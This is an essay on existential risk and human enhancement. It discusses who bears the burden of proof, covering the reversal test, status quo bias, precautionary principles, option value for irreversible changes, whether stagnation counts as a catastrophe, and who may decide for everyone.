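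Bostrom defends his focus on the living partly by pointing out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste safely, and that they often leave debts to later generations. His critics answer that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. The critics are right, and a government that gave even a small weight to future people could reach a different answer from Bostrom's, because there might be so many of them.

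Häggström's remaining objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, but a few companies could launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he suggests a solid majority of the world's population. That would be a much fairer test than life expectancy, though very hard to organise. The result would still bind those who voted against, and the unborn would have no vote, which was part of Jonas's reason for saying that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence.

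## Who carries the burden of proof

Nobody knows how many people would misuse a deadly pathogen, whether moral enhancement would work, or how quickly research can make AI safer. When the evidence is this weak, the decision may depend on which side has to prove its case. If the present state deserves the benefit of the doubt, people who want to transform humanity must show that doing so is safer. Otherwise, people who want to leave humanity as it is also need evidence.

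### The reversal test

People often prefer an option simply because they already have it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% chose to keep their unreliable supply, and fewer than 6% wanted the reliable one. Some customers may have adapted to their service, but it would be surprising if so many already had the option that suited them.

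Bostrom and Ord define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the present state. They use a reversal test to look for it. If someone thinks increasing some quantity would have bad consequences, we ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. Someone who says yes is claiming that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it. Very few levels can have that property, so the person should explain why the present one does. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

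The test applies naturally to human aggressiveness. Hardly anyone wants people to be more aggressive, so someone who also opposes making them less aggressive should say why the present level is best. Fukuyama's point that people who were never aggressive couldn't defend themselves counts against removing aggression altogether, but it doesn't show that the present level is best, because a society could become slightly less aggressive and still fight off an invader. Bostrom and Ord accept that the test is weaker for very large changes, since the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one.

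Someone might also want fewer drunken fights but as much planned violence as an army needs. They would have to answer the test separately for each kind of aggression.

Some opponents of enhancement pass the test easily. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to giving parents more control over their children's traits, and he seems to think they already have too much. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord claim.

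### Good reasons to keep the present level

The drawbacks of making a change can outweigh the benefits. Americans can admit that the metric system is better and still reasonably keep miles and pounds. The main drawback of reducing aggressiveness may be the danger to whoever does it first, because a country that made its people gentler would be vulnerable to rivals that had not.

Bostrom and Ord designed a *double reversal test* to take such costs into account. Suppose a poison has entered the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage, so people take it. Years later, the poison starts to disappear. If people do nothing, they will end up more intelligent than before the disaster. Hardly anyone would add fresh poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that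 we should therefore also welcome the therapy in a world that never had the poison, because the result is the same.

The argument is less decisive for aggressiveness. Suppose a pollutant made people more violent and a permanent treatment cancelled its effect. If the pollutant then disappeared, people would become gentler than they are now, and most of us would probably be glad. But a government whose rival had never used the treatment might want some of the old aggression back.

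Uncertainty is another reason to leave a trait alone, but only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen benefits such as music, novels and medicine, or dangers such as nuclear weapons, so the example doesn't show whether uncertainty favors changing a trait or leaving it alone.

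Finally, evolution may already have found the best level. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) therefore ask anyone proposing an enhancement to explain why, if it would be good for us, we haven't already evolved it. One acceptable answer is that conditions have changed since our ancestors were hunter-gatherers. Another is that evolution had no way of producing the change. A third is that the change would be good by our standards but wouldn't help anyone have more descendants.

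A good explanation for why evolution has not already made people less aggressive is that a bad temper became far more dangerous when people acquired better weapons, and evolution has had no time to respond. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the example of a mutation that increases reproductive success by 0.1%. It would take about 9,200 generations, or roughly 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Nuclear weapons have existed for about three generations.

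The difference between our standards and evolution's also matters. Bostrom and colleagues consider a drug that makes people more compassionate. In the past, compassionate people might have had fewer descendants because they spared enemies who later attacked, or failed to frighten them with threats of savage revenge. But we may want people to be that compassionate now. Similarly, aggression may have spread because it helped the aggressor, even if everyone else suffered.

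Their example of the peacock suggests a difficulty, however. Peacocks would probably do better as a species with smaller tails, but a single peacock with a small tail would not find a mate. Competition may keep human aggressiveness at its present level in the same way. If so, that level isn't best for humanity, but nobody can safely become less aggressive alone. Some researchers also think that sociopaths do well while they are rare because most people cooperate. Making most people gentler might then make ruthlessness more rewarding for the rest.

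Bostrom and colleagues recommend great caution in changing a trait when nobody knows why it exists. Mice engineered to have better memories were also more sensitive to pain. A treatment for aggression could have a hidden drawback too, especially if Bowles is right that hostility to outsiders evolved together with generosity within the group.

### Precaution on both sides

Precautionary principles are the best-known attempt to favour safety when evidence is uncertain. Under the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Extended to extinction, this principle allows people to act before they have proof, but it doesn't specify what they should do. Joy could cite it in favour of giving up nanotechnology, and Persson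 and Savulescu could cite it in favour of research on moral enhancement.

The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) goes further, stating that an activity should not proceed if people do not fully understand its potential harm. Sunstein (2003) rejects such strong versions of the precautionary principle because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Taken literally, the principle would forbid both altering human nature and leaving it alone while biotechnology becomes cheaper.

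Sunstein (2006) defends a narrower version of the precautionary principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*. He argues that it makes sense to guard against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, partly because politicians tend to delay when precautions cost money now and the benefits come much later. If nobody can put a probability on the outcomes, people might follow *maximin*, a rule that chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

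Maximin favours leaving humanity alone if the worst result of doing so is more ordinary wars. But if somebody could release a pathogen that kills everyone under either option, the worst outcomes are equally bad and the rule can't decide between them. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends a version of maximin, restricts it to cases in which people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Staying as we are guarantees very little if existing technology can end the species. People then have to compare probabilities, however rough. Humanity's long survival is little help in estimating them because it is mainly evidence about natural disasters.

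### Keeping what we have

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. He does not claim that the present is safer, or even better. On his account, we can value something as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to us. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this by imagining that Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use the material for a slightly better sculpture. On Cohen's view, he should keep the *David*.

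Cohen applied this to human nature. He would not want to remove all our bad features, even envy, because they are "part of the package" that makes us the creatures we cherish. This directly answers the reversal test, because Cohen can agree that people would be better with less envy or aggression and still have a reason to keep people as they are. That reason doesn't rest on a mistake about consequences, so pointing out a bias doesn't refute it.

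Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, notes that Cohen declined to say how to weigh this reason against other values. Pugh and colleagues report that Cohen thought justice always outweighed it, and they argue that the survival of humanity could outweigh it too. They must be right about survival, because if humanity dies out, none of its features will survive.

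They also distinguish improving something from replacing it. All Souls College in Oxford installed electricity and remained the same college, but turning its chapel into a gym would threaten its identity. By this standard, it would be easy to accept a drug that helped a man control his envy and save his marriage, but much harder to accept Walker's posthumans, who would form a new genus.

In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) gives Cohen's view a more modest basis, starting from the fact that people become attached to the things in their lives and find it painful to lose them. This is a reason to change slowly, but it probably can't justify keeping human nature fixed forever, because later generations would become attached to whatever they grew up with.

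### Steps that people can't take back

A better argument for caution is that some mistakes are permanent. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* connects the precautionary principle with the maxim "Live to fight another day". Economists call the benefit of being able to choose later *option value*.

Suppose a change is equally likely to bring a gain of 10 or a loss of 10. If people can reverse the change, they lose only 1 from a bad result. Waiting for more evidence also brings a loss of 1, which includes the danger of a catastrophe in the meantime.

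| Plan | Average result |
|---|---|
| Make a reversible change now | 4.5 |
| Make an irreversible change now | 0 |
| Wait, then find out for certain whether the change is good | 4 |
| Wait, then get evidence that is right 75% of the time | 1.5 |
| Wait and learn nothing | −1 |

People should try the reversible change at once but wait before making the irreversible one, even though the possible gains are the same. Waiting is worthwhile only if they learn enough from it, which in this example means the evidence has to be right more than 60% of the time.

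It is fair to demand more proof for proposals that are harder to reverse. A drug that wears off overnight needs less proof than an edited gene that children will inherit. Creating successors more capable than us needs the most, because they might not let us reverse the decision. Even if we could get rid of them, they might have as much right to live as we do. A government that pauses development, by contrast, can restart it the next year.

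A pause can still have permanent results, such as the deaths that occur during it, or human extinction if a pathogen escaped. The pause may also be hard to end, as Hanson fears of Ord's long reflection. It therefore deserves a presumption in its favour only while its yearly risk is fairly low and people are using the time to learn. Ord's preferred moratorium on superintelligence puts the burden of proof on developers, which seems right because building superintelligence would be so hard to reverse.

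### Is stagnation a catastrophe?

Option value depends on which options are worth keeping. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field of existential risk has decided this in advance. They criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism with the moral views that we should maximise total wellbeing and that effects on the very long-run future should often decide what we do now.

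They mainly criticize Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, objecting that it puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Under this definition, people must also either build technologies that might kill them or stop and suffer an existential catastrophe anyway.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people share these values. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, for example, found that 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be correct, but think it is risky to rely on that view alone. They would study the risk of extinction separately from the question of which futures are good.

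A defender of Bostrom can reply that leaving stagnation out of the definition also involves a value judgement. It treats a billion years of diseases nobody can cure as no great loss, and assumes that later generations will not mind having no way out. Bostrom's definition covers only permanent failures, so a halt that people could end would not qualify. And putting two outcomes in the same category doesn't mean they are equally bad.

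Both sides could make their values explicit instead. Suppose that over some long period, a halt carries a 10% risk of extinction and transformation carries 20%. Let *v* be the value of a future without further development, as a fraction of the value of a successfully transformed one. The halt is worth 0.9*v* and transformation 0.8, so the halt is better if *v* is above about 0.89. People who treat stagnation as a total loss set *v* to 0, and people who compare only the risks of extinction set it to 1, but many would choose something in between.

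The case against halting doesn't depend entirely on this choice, because someone who would be happy with today's technology forever still has to worry about nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Cremer and Kemp say they have seen no convincing analysis showing that we couldn't protect ourselves with current technology and better use of resources. This reasonably challenges Ord's claim that natural disasters would eventually destroy a world that stopped developing, since that could take hundreds of thousands of years. It is less reassuring about weapons, because governments have been able to disarm for decades and haven't.

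### Who may decide for everyone

If any one group can take an irreversible step, the most optimistic group effectively decides. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a dangerous technology, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 65%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. In practice, the burden of proof then falls on the people who want to stop the release, whatever philosophers conclude about where it should fall.

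Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to discuss such risks and the wider public to approve the resulting policies. They argue that the people who would bear a risk should choose whether to take it, and that groups with varied backgrounds and opinions make fewer mistakes. They also worry about what governments do when frightened. The threat of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to let the president order a launch alone.

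That example also shows that people have not consented to the present state of the world any more than they have to transforming it. Most of the world never agreed to live with nuclear arsenals. A worldwide halt would also bind everyone, including people with incurable diseases who might gladly accept more risk.

Status quo bias and the wording of the question can also affect how people vote. Bostrom and Ord describe a well-known experiment in which people chose a response to a disease that was expected to kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% did when told that 400 people would die under the same programme. A vote on whether to "halt progress" could easily go differently from a vote on whether to "risk extinction". An assembly could partly guard against these biases by giving half its members each wording, and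 by asking anyone who rejected both faster and slower development why the present speed was right.
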